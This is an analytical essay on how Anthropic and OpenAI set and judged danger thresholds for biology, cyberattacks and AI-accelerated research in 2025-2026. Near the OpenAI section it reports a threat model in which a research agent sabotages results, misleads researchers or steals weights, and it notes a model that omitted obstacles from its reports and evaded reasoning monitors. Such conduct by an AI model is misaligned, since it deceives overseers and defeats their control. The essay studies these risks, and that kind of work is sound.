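The risk of confusion was greater in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that "we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Someone who read only his post would have thought OpenAI had found that the model had the capability.

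OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. It set a minimum score on one test for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, which was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

The clearest improvement was in simulated networks, where the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. This rule is sensible for a precaution, which should depend on the best a model can do, but it overstates the model's reliability.

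The two models scored almost the same on the consistency test, at 90% and 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. Each model tried 34 challenges three times, so if this test decided the rating, the difference was about three attempts.

There was also good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of High. It failed the scenario that required avoiding a network's detection system and solved none of Irregular's challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. These results suggest that the model is less likely to succeed against a well-defended target, but OpenAI's definition of High also covers a model that automates finding and exploiting important flaws.

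OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitored accounts for signs of attacks. It sent some risky requests to a less capable model, and people who often used the advanced cyber abilities had to verify their identity.

### Known weapons in 2026

Anthropic also treated its 2026 models as passing CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold". Earlier, less capable models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been "conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities", so Anthropic treated Opus 5 the same way. Opus 5 got the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

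By then the test results were stronger. Opus 5 scored 80.2% and 87.2% on the two long virology tasks, and 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. On the test of getting past DNA suppliers' checks, it produced workable designs that evaded at least one screening method for seven of ten pathogens. It would have had to do this for all ten to reach Anthropic's lower level of concern.

Both scores on the long tasks were above 80%, which in 2025 Anthropic would have taken as showing that the danger was real. In 2026 it kept the 80% mark but treated a higher score only as "notable". The 2026 capability threshold, CB-1, isn't identical to the 2025 one, though both concern significant help to people with basic technical training. The change in how Anthropic treats high scores suggests that it no longer trusts these tasks to show that a model is dangerous. It also had little practical reason to settle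 the question, since the safeguards were already on.

### Why Anthropic held that CB-2 was not crossed

Anthropic's wording was much firmer on novel weapons: it "determined" that Opus 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, although the model had scored above the levels set for notable ability on both sets of tests for that threshold. On the RNA design task, for example, its average result was higher than that of three-quarters of the human participants.

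Anthropic considers these tests "necessary but insufficient", because CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist throughout a project. A specialist must decide what matters over weeks or months, usually without a score to measure progress. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was excellent at well-defined tasks but often got lost in checking its own work and spent too much effort on details. Anthropic's main example was the two failed protein-design campaigns.

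In one version of the RNA task, Anthropic gave models much more time, eight graded reports from earlier attempts, and instructions to improve on them. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5 on almost every measure, which suggests it was not as good at learning from previous work. Anthropic also noted that it carefully sets up its tests to bring out the best in a model, which even experienced researchers find hard to do.

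This is a fair argument that Opus 5 probably wasn't a substitute for a top specialist. It is weaker than the wording suggests, because the failed campaigns don't show what the model would do with better instructions or supporting software. When Anthropic couldn't be sure about known weapons, it treated the threshold as crossed, but for novel weapons it accepted limited evidence as enough to conclude that the threshold had not been crossed.

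The more demanding wording of CB-2 partly justifies this. An unreliable model can still help a beginner, but it can't replace a specialist if it stops working for the last eight hours of a one-day job. That reasoning doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which completed the same campaign, so Anthropic needs other evidence that it is below CB-2.

### Why usefulness and precautions can't be subtracted

A successful result sets a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that has designed a working protein, for example, can do at least that. To rule out a danger, a developer needs an upper bound, which means showing that the model stays below the danger threshold even with the best help. Developers switch on safeguards as a precaution when they can't show this.

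Suppose ability in some field is measured from 0 to 100 and models become dangerous at 70. Published research shows that a certain model reaches at least 40. The developer switches on safeguards because its tests can't rule out an ability as high as 80. The demonstrated level is still 30 points below the danger point, but someone who treats the safeguards as a finding of danger will conclude that models are already dangerous at 40.

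With better tests, the developer might have lowered its upper bound to 65 and left the safeguards off, even though the model would be the same. Poor tests can therefore make the gap look smaller. The gap can also look too large if it is judged by the published successes, since the model's true ability might be 68, much closer to danger than anyone has shown.

Upper bounds on a model's abilities are hard to establish, but developers can try to make their tests stricter. For example, when OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that refusing to answer doesn't make a model appear safe.

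OpenAI also ran a quiz that came closer to giving an upper bound on the model's benefit. People with scientific training outside biology answered questions about making anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. With ChatGPT agent, they scored an average of 50.5% for abrin and 36.9% for anthrax, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% without it. The results make a large benefit, of 0.6 standard deviations or more, unlikely. But this was only a written test, and because participants used a version with safeguards, the results are better evidence about the protected product than about the underlying model.

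### What an outsider could infer from a 10% rule

None of these companies has published the probability of danger at which it switches on safeguards. Suppose a developer does so whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. This makes sense if missing a real danger would be at least nine times as bad as guarding against one that isn't there. If it is exactly nine times as bad, the expected harms are equal at 10% (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1).

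When a developer activates safeguards, an outsider who trusts the developer can infer that it estimates a more than 10% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, but not whether the estimate is 11% or 90%. If most estimates are close to 10%, about nine in ten activations will guard against a capability the model doesn't have, even when the rule is working as intended.

A weak test can easily lead a developer to switch on safeguards for this reason. If 5% of models at a certain level have the capability, and the test flags 90% of those and 40% of the rest, then out of 1,000 models it would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 380 of the 950 harmless ones. A flagged model would have a 10.6% chance (45 in 425) of being dangerous, which is just enough for the developer to act.

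Suppose the developer releases three more models of equal ability and switches on safeguards for each. If each model had failed a new, independent test of the same quality, the chance that models at this level are dangerous would rise to about 57%. But if the original test is saturated and now flags every model, dangerous or not, the three new activations add no information, and the estimate stays at 10.6% even though the public has seen four warnings.

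Real models usually improve from one release to the next, and that improvement should raise the probability somewhat. An outsider would need other evidence to judge how much the improvement matters.

### Early warnings or saturated tests

The activation of these safeguards could be an early warning that danger is near. It could also result from tests that have become too easy for the models, from legal caution, or from a wish for publicity. Later evidence favours the first explanation in cybersecurity and leaves the question open in biology.

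In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It also rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High. In February 2026, it activated safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, and by September it had found that Astra was Critical. In hindsight, the February activation looks like a good early warning, whether or not GPT-5.3-Codex itself was High.

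There has been no comparable confirmation in biology. Active Site's laboratory trial in summer 2025 included Opus 4 without its classifiers. The results ruled out a fivefold benefit to beginners but not a doubling. When Anthropic first switched on the safeguards, it may therefore have been guarding against a capability that Opus 4 didn't have. Looking back later, Anthropic still called the decision precautionary. Newer models give better advice, but without a laboratory trial of them, nobody can say whether the warning was early or wrong.

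In June 2025, Ho and Berg thought the available tests didn't provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic's decision to switch on safeguards largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and couldn't rule it out. These judgements are consistent, since taking a precaution requires much less evidence than concluding that the danger is real.

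Saturated tests explain the later decisions to switch on biology safeguards better than they explain the first. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both beat the experts on the saturated virology test, but only Opus 4 got the stronger safeguards, so other evidence must have made the difference. By 2026, both companies were largely applying earlier decisions to new models that were at least as capable. This is a sensible safety rule, but it means that a long series of such decisions should count as little more than one warning.

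There is little evidence that developers switched on the safeguards out of legal caution. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 mentions California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. But California passed its law in September 2025, after the first activations, so it can't have required them. Lawyers may have had other concerns, but the developers' published explanations don't mention any.

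Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, because a precaution can improve a company's reputation. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent as High even without definitive evidence. Some of the promised protections are also difficult to check. The post *ChatGPT Agent* argues that OpenAI's High-level security standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

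The safeguards also cause problems that customers notice. In OpenAI's difficult test, about a third of what the slower model flagged was harmless, and Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. Ho and Berg point out that companies have a reason to test too little or understate dangers, because doing so avoids such problems. Publicity may well have influenced how the companies announced their precautions, but it does not explain well why they accepted safeguards that inconvenience customers.

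## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

A developer's own staff use its model every day for AI research, the work that the threshold describes, so evidence that the model helps them is also evidence of danger. In biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, the developer has to estimate what other people could do with the model.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. It is dangerous partly because of its speed. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves developers less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts working on its successor.

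In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI declared, a week apart, that they had each met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the two declarations mean quite different things.

### What each company has to find

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its two levels for AI self-improvement as follows:

- **High:** the model's impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid ...", compared with what those researchers had in 2024.
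- **Critical:** the model can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept either of two signs. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, kept up for several months.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 also had two levels. The lower one was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that reaching it would trigger new security protections. The upper level was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective scaling averaged about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of progress at that rate in a single year would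 be roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

Anthropic's 2026 policy has a single threshold. It applies if a model can substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, or if Anthropic observes or expects that AI will speed up progress enough to fit two years of it into one.

OpenAI's High level concerns how much a model helps each researcher, while Anthropic's twofold test concerns how fast the company's models improve. A model that doubled every researcher's output might well be as good as a capable assistant, which would meet High. But it would double the pace of improvement only if nothing else limited that pace, and the supply of chips usually does. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold pace, so Anthropic's test falls somewhere between OpenAI's two levels.

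Anthropic's old junior-researcher test doesn't correspond to any point on this scale. A model could double everyone's output without being able to replace a junior researcher, because people would do the parts it couldn't. A model that could fully replace a junior researcher might have a much larger effect, since a company could run thousands of copies.

### Full marks and small surveys

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the model scored near the top of the company's tests of AI research tasks. On the training-code test, for example, it made the program about 16 times faster, while Anthropic's threshold for concern was four times. The tests could no longer show that the model fell short of a junior researcher.

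Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 18 employees who used the model a lot. None of them thought it had reached the threshold, but they estimated that it had multiplied their output by a median of 2 and a mean of about 3.2.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, criticised the Opus 4.5 card for supporting its conclusion weakly. He was right, because even if none of the 18 people in a survey holds a view, as many as 15% of the people they represent could still hold it, at 95% confidence. METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to think that the employees surveyed overestimated their speed-up, but employees who can't tell how much a model helps them may also misjudge whether it could replace a colleague.

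In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. Again, nobody thought the model could replace a junior researcher. They estimated that it increased output by 30% to 700%. The median was still a doubling, and the mean had fallen to about 2.5 times. Opus 4.6 was clearly the better model, with a time horizon more than twice as long on METR's chart, so a survey of this size evidently can't detect even large improvements.

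### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic made the same case at greater length in its Risk Report of February 2026. METR reviewed the section on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The main complaint about evidence in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns the staff survey. METR objected to its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. A yes-or-no question about replacing a junior researcher, for example, can't distinguish a model that is nowhere near the threshold from one that is a month away. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

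METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do the research alone. A company might then make much faster progress, with all the risks that brings, while every employee truthfully said that the model couldn't replace anyone.

METR criticized Anthropic for not showing that Opus 4.6 was not dangerous, but did not conclude that it was. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on April 27 and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The criticisms above are from the second review. Neither review covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced by then.

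### Why a fourfold speed-up might not double progress

The employees' estimates rose quickly after that, while Anthropic kept finding that its models were below the threshold:

| Model | Employees' estimates of their own output | Estimated pace of progress | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 | – | Below the old test |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 | – | Below the old test |
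| Mythos Preview (April) | Geometric mean about 4 times | – | Below |
| Mythos 5 (June) | About 6 times | – | Below |
| Opus 5 (July) | – | – | Below |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | – | At least 1.5 times | Below |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | About 12 times, with the best internal model | 1.88 times | Below, but see the stock-market filing |

Anthropic could accept that individual researchers work four times as fast and still deny that AI progress has doubled in speed, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast doesn't get four times as many chips.

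A simple formula shows how much this matters:

pace of progress = (research labour)ᵃ × (everything else)

The exponent *a* is the weight of research labour, between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.3 and everything else stays the same, making researchers four times as productive multiplies the speed of progress by 4^0.3, or about 1.5. Doubling the speed would take a tenfold gain in productivity. If *a* is 0.5, a fourfold gain is enough.

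Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview was therefore reasonable if chips matter a lot or if employees overestimated the benefit. But it was less secure than it might seem, because nobody knows the value of *a* well. By autumn the margin was much smaller. With *a* at 0.3, the sixfold gain reported for Mythos 5 gives a pace of 1.7 times, and the twelvefold gain gives 2.1. Anthropic could then keep its estimate below two only by discounting what its employees said, which is fair with informal polls but an uncomfortable basis for a safety decision.

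People at METR also debated how to convert Anthropic's activity figures. The title of one note on METR's research page includes the claim that "Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x", and the note apparently starts from the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Under most values of *a*, a twofold gain for researchers produces well under twofold progress.

In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research ability and met neither part of the threshold. This finding relied on comparison with a stronger model, as the finding on novel weapons did.

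Anthropic had by then restricted some help with AI research anyway. The June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described measures that make Claude less effective at developing frontier language models, including work on training pipelines and AI chip design. Anthropic said it had acted because recent models could speed up their own development, and that it wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, warned that users might not notice the change. Outside testers who try Fable 5 on such tasks could easily underestimate how much the underlying model helps Anthropic's own researchers.

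### The trend line

Because the task tests were saturated and the surveys unreliable, Anthropic gave more weight to a trend line. It compares how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after a certain date. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, progress was 1.9 times as fast. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, five extra points on this scale roughly double a model's chance of success on a given task.

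The line can be misleading when few models follow the break. If one unusually good model raises the scores and later models improve at the old rate, the pace hasn't changed, but for the first few months this looks almost the same as a lasting acceleration. Anthropic initially reported a one-time jump, then wrote in the November 9, 2026 system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that a change of slope now fitted better.

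The estimates rose with each card that autumn. thezvi gives at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5, about 1.7 for a Haiku model, and 1.88 for Mythos 5.2 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28). When Anthropic fitted the line 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher, but it still concluded that using the model internally did not double its rate of progress.

thezvi calls this gaslighting, on the grounds that a company can't rule out a factor of two when a third of its own estimates reach it. That is a strong objection if the threshold concerns total acceleration. But Anthropic's wording for Opus 5 was "AI-attributable acceleration", and some of the increase had other causes. If AI accounted for 80% of it, as METR roughly estimated, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. For AI alone to double the pace, the trend would have to reach about 2.7, which is above the top of the interval.

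So the observed data probably didn't meet the threshold on a strict reading, though the 80% figure is uncertain and most of the evidence for it is secret. Rodriguez reports that METR considered other causes, such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough. These may have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. If AI caused all of the increase, thezvi's objection holds.

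Measured acceleration also depends on the baseline, since a company will find less of it if the baseline period was already fast. The trend line compares recent progress with the rate before October 2025, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average from 2018 to 2024.

### Mythos 5.2 and a threshold met on expectation

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. METR had good reason for its uncertainty about this, because Anthropic had told it that the model solved a clear majority of tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. The model also nearly saturated a long task on which earlier models had scored between half and three-quarters.

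The version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. thezvi suspects Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay below the threshold. There is no direct evidence of this, and an early version can differ from the final one for many ordinary reasons.

On November 10, the day after the release, Anthropic amended the registration statement for its sale of shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). thezvi quotes the new text, in which the company says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it has observed from current models.

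The card and the filing are consistent, because the card covers one model and the policy also covers expected progress. But someone who read only the card would have misjudged where the company stood. Companies have strong legal reasons to disclose risks in securities filings, which may be why the clearest statement appeared there.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, describes an updated filing in milder terms. It says Anthropic reported that it might soon reach the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also said it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control.

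Outside pressure had been building for a week. In its August risk report, Anthropic had said its models were below the threshold. METR read both the public and private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Based on the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she did not present this as METR's official finding.

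Some of these people had expected a much smaller speed-up. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Their new view is somewhat more credible because they were sceptical before they saw the evidence.

Rodriguez writes that by the time the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to have taken serious steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on November 5 that a report on where the company stood against its policy would follow within weeks, along with new security measures.

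### OpenAI's five tests

In July 2026, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be below its High threshold for self-improvement, although the model could already do some of the work involved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, from a short and rather vague prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol found a training configuration, selected chips and ran the script for the later stages of a smaller model's training. This is useful engineering, but it is far from inventing a better way to train. The model also scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark for recursive self-improvement.

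On November 17, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met High. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, did not. thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, which describes five tests. The first two below belong to an initial stage and the other three to a secondary stage:

- **Internal Research Debugging:** the model gets the code and logs of experiments that failed at OpenAI and has to find the cause. This is close to what staff used to ask colleagues for on the company's support channel.
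- **KernelGen 1P:** the model writes a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a chip. It has to run faster than a reference version on OpenAI's own chip and produce the same output.
- **NanoGPT:** the model has to reduce the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a fixed level of accuracy.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** the model gets a language model that has already been trained and must make it better at one task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
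- **MLE-Bench Revised:** the model trains a machine-learning system on data from a competition. OpenAI scores its predictions on examples that it held back and ranks them against reference solutions.

The largest change from earlier models, which thezvi calls "a huge jump", was on NanoGPT. He takes it as a sign of how quickly models go from little help on a task to very helpful once they are good enough.

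That might happen on this test because gains in training speed multiply. If each useful change cuts the time by 5%, a model that finds five changes reduces a 100-minute run to 77 minutes, and one that finds 30 reduces it to about 21. A model that gets better at testing ideas and keeping the ones that work can therefore improve its result sharply, even if no single idea is better than before. So a big jump on NanoGPT doesn't imply an equally big jump in the model's value to a researcher.

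A computer can score all five tests, and models do best on this sort of problem, as they did in the alignment studies. None of the tests requires a model to decide what is worth researching. This omission would be a serious weakness in tests for Critical, but it matters less for High, which only requires the equivalent of a good engineering assistant. Engineering assistants spend much of their time fixing failed runs and making code faster.

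OpenAI also has more direct evidence from the internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. The poll's question was almost the definition of High. The poll was small and the choice was hypothetical, but together with the five tests it makes the finding quite convincing. thezvi also thinks the tests are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

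Astra and Sol look closer on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, where thezvi found very little distance between them, although only one met the High threshold. The index covers many kinds of tasks, so it may miss a difference that shows up mainly in AI research. The two models may also lie just on either side of the threshold.

OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has released externally that meets its High threshold. This leaves open whether a model it used only internally had met the threshold earlier. Most of the danger from AI that speeds up AI research would come from such internal use.

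The threat model in OpenAI's card also covers work inside the company. A model doing research could alter test results, create bad training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. If nobody noticed, the damage could carry over into later models and their safety measures. A research agent might also get hold of passwords or a model's weights and run without permission.

Some of the card's other findings are more worrying in this light than the research scores. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. Those are sensible steps, but this kind of monitoring depends on the model's reasoning being trustworthy.

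### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If models double the speed of research once and then add no further speedup, progress continues at the new rate. Progress runs away only if each generation of models shortens the wait for the next one.

In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* on METR's site. It presents an economic model of how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. The basic condition for sustaining it is easy to work out in a simplified version of the model.

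Suppose each new generation of models makes research *s* times faster than the last one did. But the easy improvements come first, so each generation also takes *d* times as much research as the one before. Then

time for the next generation = time for the last one × d/s

If *s* is 1.6 and *d* is 2, each generation takes 1.25 times as long as the last. A 12-month generation is followed by one of 15 months, then one of almost 19, and the acceleration fades. If *d* is only 1.2, the ratio is 0.75, and the generations take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 and so on. The total approaches 48 months, so in theory infinitely many generations would fit within four years. That can't happen, because making chips and running experiments takes some minimum time, but progress could become extremely fast before it reached those limits.

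The answer therefore depends heavily on whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose each generation doubles the productivity of research labour. If research depended only on labour, *s* would be 2, and the acceleration would continue as long as each generation needed less than twice as much research as the last. With the earlier exponent of 0.3 and a fixed number of chips, *s* is only about 1.23, so the acceleration would continue only if each generation needed less than 23% more research than the last.

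More chips would help, and Anthropic has committed to buying a great many. But if progress needs a growing supply of chips to continue, its speed depends on how fast people can build data centres, and AI research alone is no longer driving it.

METR's findings at Anthropic are some of the only evidence on which case is closer to reality. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. The Indian Express reports that METR saw some signs that this would soon change. These findings fit either a lasting acceleration or one that fades after a year or two. Outsiders would need the analysis of individual bottlenecks to estimate *s*,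 but Anthropic redacted it.

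## Whether the gap widened or narrowed across model generations

No test measures the gap directly, so any trend has to come from comparing the records of usefulness and danger by date. For each generation, the table gives the strongest research help anyone has shown and the most serious danger status any large developer reported. "Below" means developers placed their models under the thresholds for stronger safeguards. "Precaution" means a developer couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, and "finding" means it concluded the model had one.

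| Generation | Strongest research help | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Workable laboratory protocols | Below | Below | Below |
| Early 2025 | Idea matching unpublished research | Precaution | Below | Below |
| Late 2025 | Improved cloning recipe | Precaution | Precaution (Google only) | Below |
| Spring 2026 | 271 Firefox flaws fixed | Precaution | Precaution | Below |
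| Summer 2026 | Enzyme system spotted in viruses | Precaution | High, basis unclear | Below |
| Autumn 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | High, worded as a finding | Finding: Critical | Finding: High |

The rows mix models from several companies. In autumn 2026, for example, an internal version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while OpenAI's models had the most serious danger ratings.

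Two entries are hard to classify. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity, but it also uses that label when it can't rule out that a model reaches that level. According to AI Productivity, OpenAI had first applied High as a precaution to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and then to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model.

The other is biology in autumn 2026, when OpenAI's wording probably changed more than the evidence did. In the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that the model meets High in biology and chemistry. In 2025 it had said it lacked definitive evidence about its models. The new wording presents a finding rather than a precaution, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's biology tests, and nobody appears to have published a new laboratory trial.

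### Levels left and months between

One way to measure the gap is to count the threshold levels a model has yet to reach. OpenAI's scale suits this because it has the same two levels in every field. In 2024 its models had two levels left to reach in each of biology, cybersecurity and AI research. By November 2026 they had one left in biology, one in AI research and none in cybersecurity. They reached the first biology level in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and both cybersecurity levels within seven months in 2026.

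This history includes precautions as well as findings. If only findings count, biology kept both levels until OpenAI changed its wording in November 2026, and cybersecurity may have gone from two levels to none on one day in September.

The other measure is the time between the first well-documented research help in a field and the first finding of danger there. In cybersecurity, this was about six months: Anthropic reported the first batch of Firefox flaws in March 2026, and OpenAI declared Critical on September 1. In biology, GPT-5's cloning protocol was published in December 2025. The interval is 11 months if OpenAI's November 2026 wording counts as a finding of danger; otherwise, there has been no such finding yet.

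In AI research, whether the gap widened or narrowed depends on whose documentation one accepts. Anthropic declared its threshold met on November 10, 2026, five months after it published its own figures on how much code Claude writes, but only five days after METR published the first detailed outside review.

The two measures differ most on AI research. By number of levels, it is tied with biology and further from the top than cybersecurity. By number of months, it has the shortest interval of the three, and biology has the longest.

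Neither measure is good. The number of levels doesn't measure how much help researchers get, so it stays the same when a model becomes far more useful without crossing a threshold. It also leaves out price. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work at less than a third of the cost, which matters a lot to a laboratory with a small budget. The number of months is a single figure for each field, so it can't show a change from one generation to the next. While a field has no finding, that number also grows by one every month, even if nothing happens.

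If precautions counted as findings of danger, those findings would come before the evidence of usefulness in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic turned on biology safeguards seven months before the cloning result, and OpenAI turned on cyber safeguards a month before the Firefox report.

Combining the levels into one number would tell readers very little. The average number of levels left fell from two in 2024 to two-thirds in November 2026, but it would also be two-thirds if models had reached Critical in biology and only High in cybersecurity, which would be a very different and probably more frightening situation. A combined figure also needs weights for the fields, and there is no neutral way to decide how many proofs or fixed browser flaws are worth a given chance of a pandemic.

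### Opus 5 and how far a developer can choose

Claude Opus 5 is the best evidence that models with similar general ability can differ in dangerous ability. It scored 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly above Fable 5's 161, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. But it was much worse at turning software flaws into attacks than Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. Anthropic had not trained Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributed its skill at them to general improvement.

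The measured gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 depended heavily on the test, and short or easy tasks alone would have shown little of it. On two tests that involved writing attacks, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours, but fell behind when they had six. In attacks on Firefox, Opus 5 had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5, but its rate of full success was only about halfway between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

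Because Opus 5 was less dangerous, Anthropic could loosen the model's classifiers, which benefited users. Anthropic said they would trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. On FrontierBench, the share of cases in which the classifiers triggered fell from 42% to 5%. A slightly weaker model that answers is more useful to a programmer looking for flaws in her own code than a stronger one that refuses. In this case, Anthropic had widened the gap at least partly on purpose.

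It is less clear how much of this the training caused. Opus 5 is in a lower tier than Mythos 5, and thezvi suspects that size matters too, because a larger model gains most on the hardest, most complicated tasks. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would need to test an Opus-sized model with cyber training or a Mythos-sized one without it.

thezvi also predicted in July that staying small and skipping cyber training wouldn't work for long. That seems to have been right. In September, Anthropic still found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. But by November the Opus line had nearly caught up. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering 1,829 known flaws, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mediasat's *Anthropic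 launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) adds that, in a footnote, Anthropic described the two as roughly equal on its other tests.

Opus 5.5 may have had cyber training that Opus 5 lacked, in which case Anthropic narrowed the gap deliberately. If it had no such training, general improvement closed most of the gap within two months. Writing attacks depends on the same skills as other difficult programming, so a developer who keeps improving a model's programming can probably delay its ability to write attacks by about a generation, but can't prevent it.

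Developers have less choice in the other fields. In AI research they have almost none, because a model that is bad at speeding up the work is also of little use to the company's own researchers. In biology, leaving out some training data might limit a model's specialised knowledge. But Opus 5's shortfall there came mainly from poor judgement on long projects, such as endlessly checking its own work. Developers have no reason to build in that flaw, and will want to fix it for ordinary customers. thezvi argues that a smart user could already work around it with better instructions. If so, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in biology was smaller than Anthropic's finding implied.

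### Fable and Mythos

A developer can also leave the ability in the model and restrict who can use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, and Anthropic vets them for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

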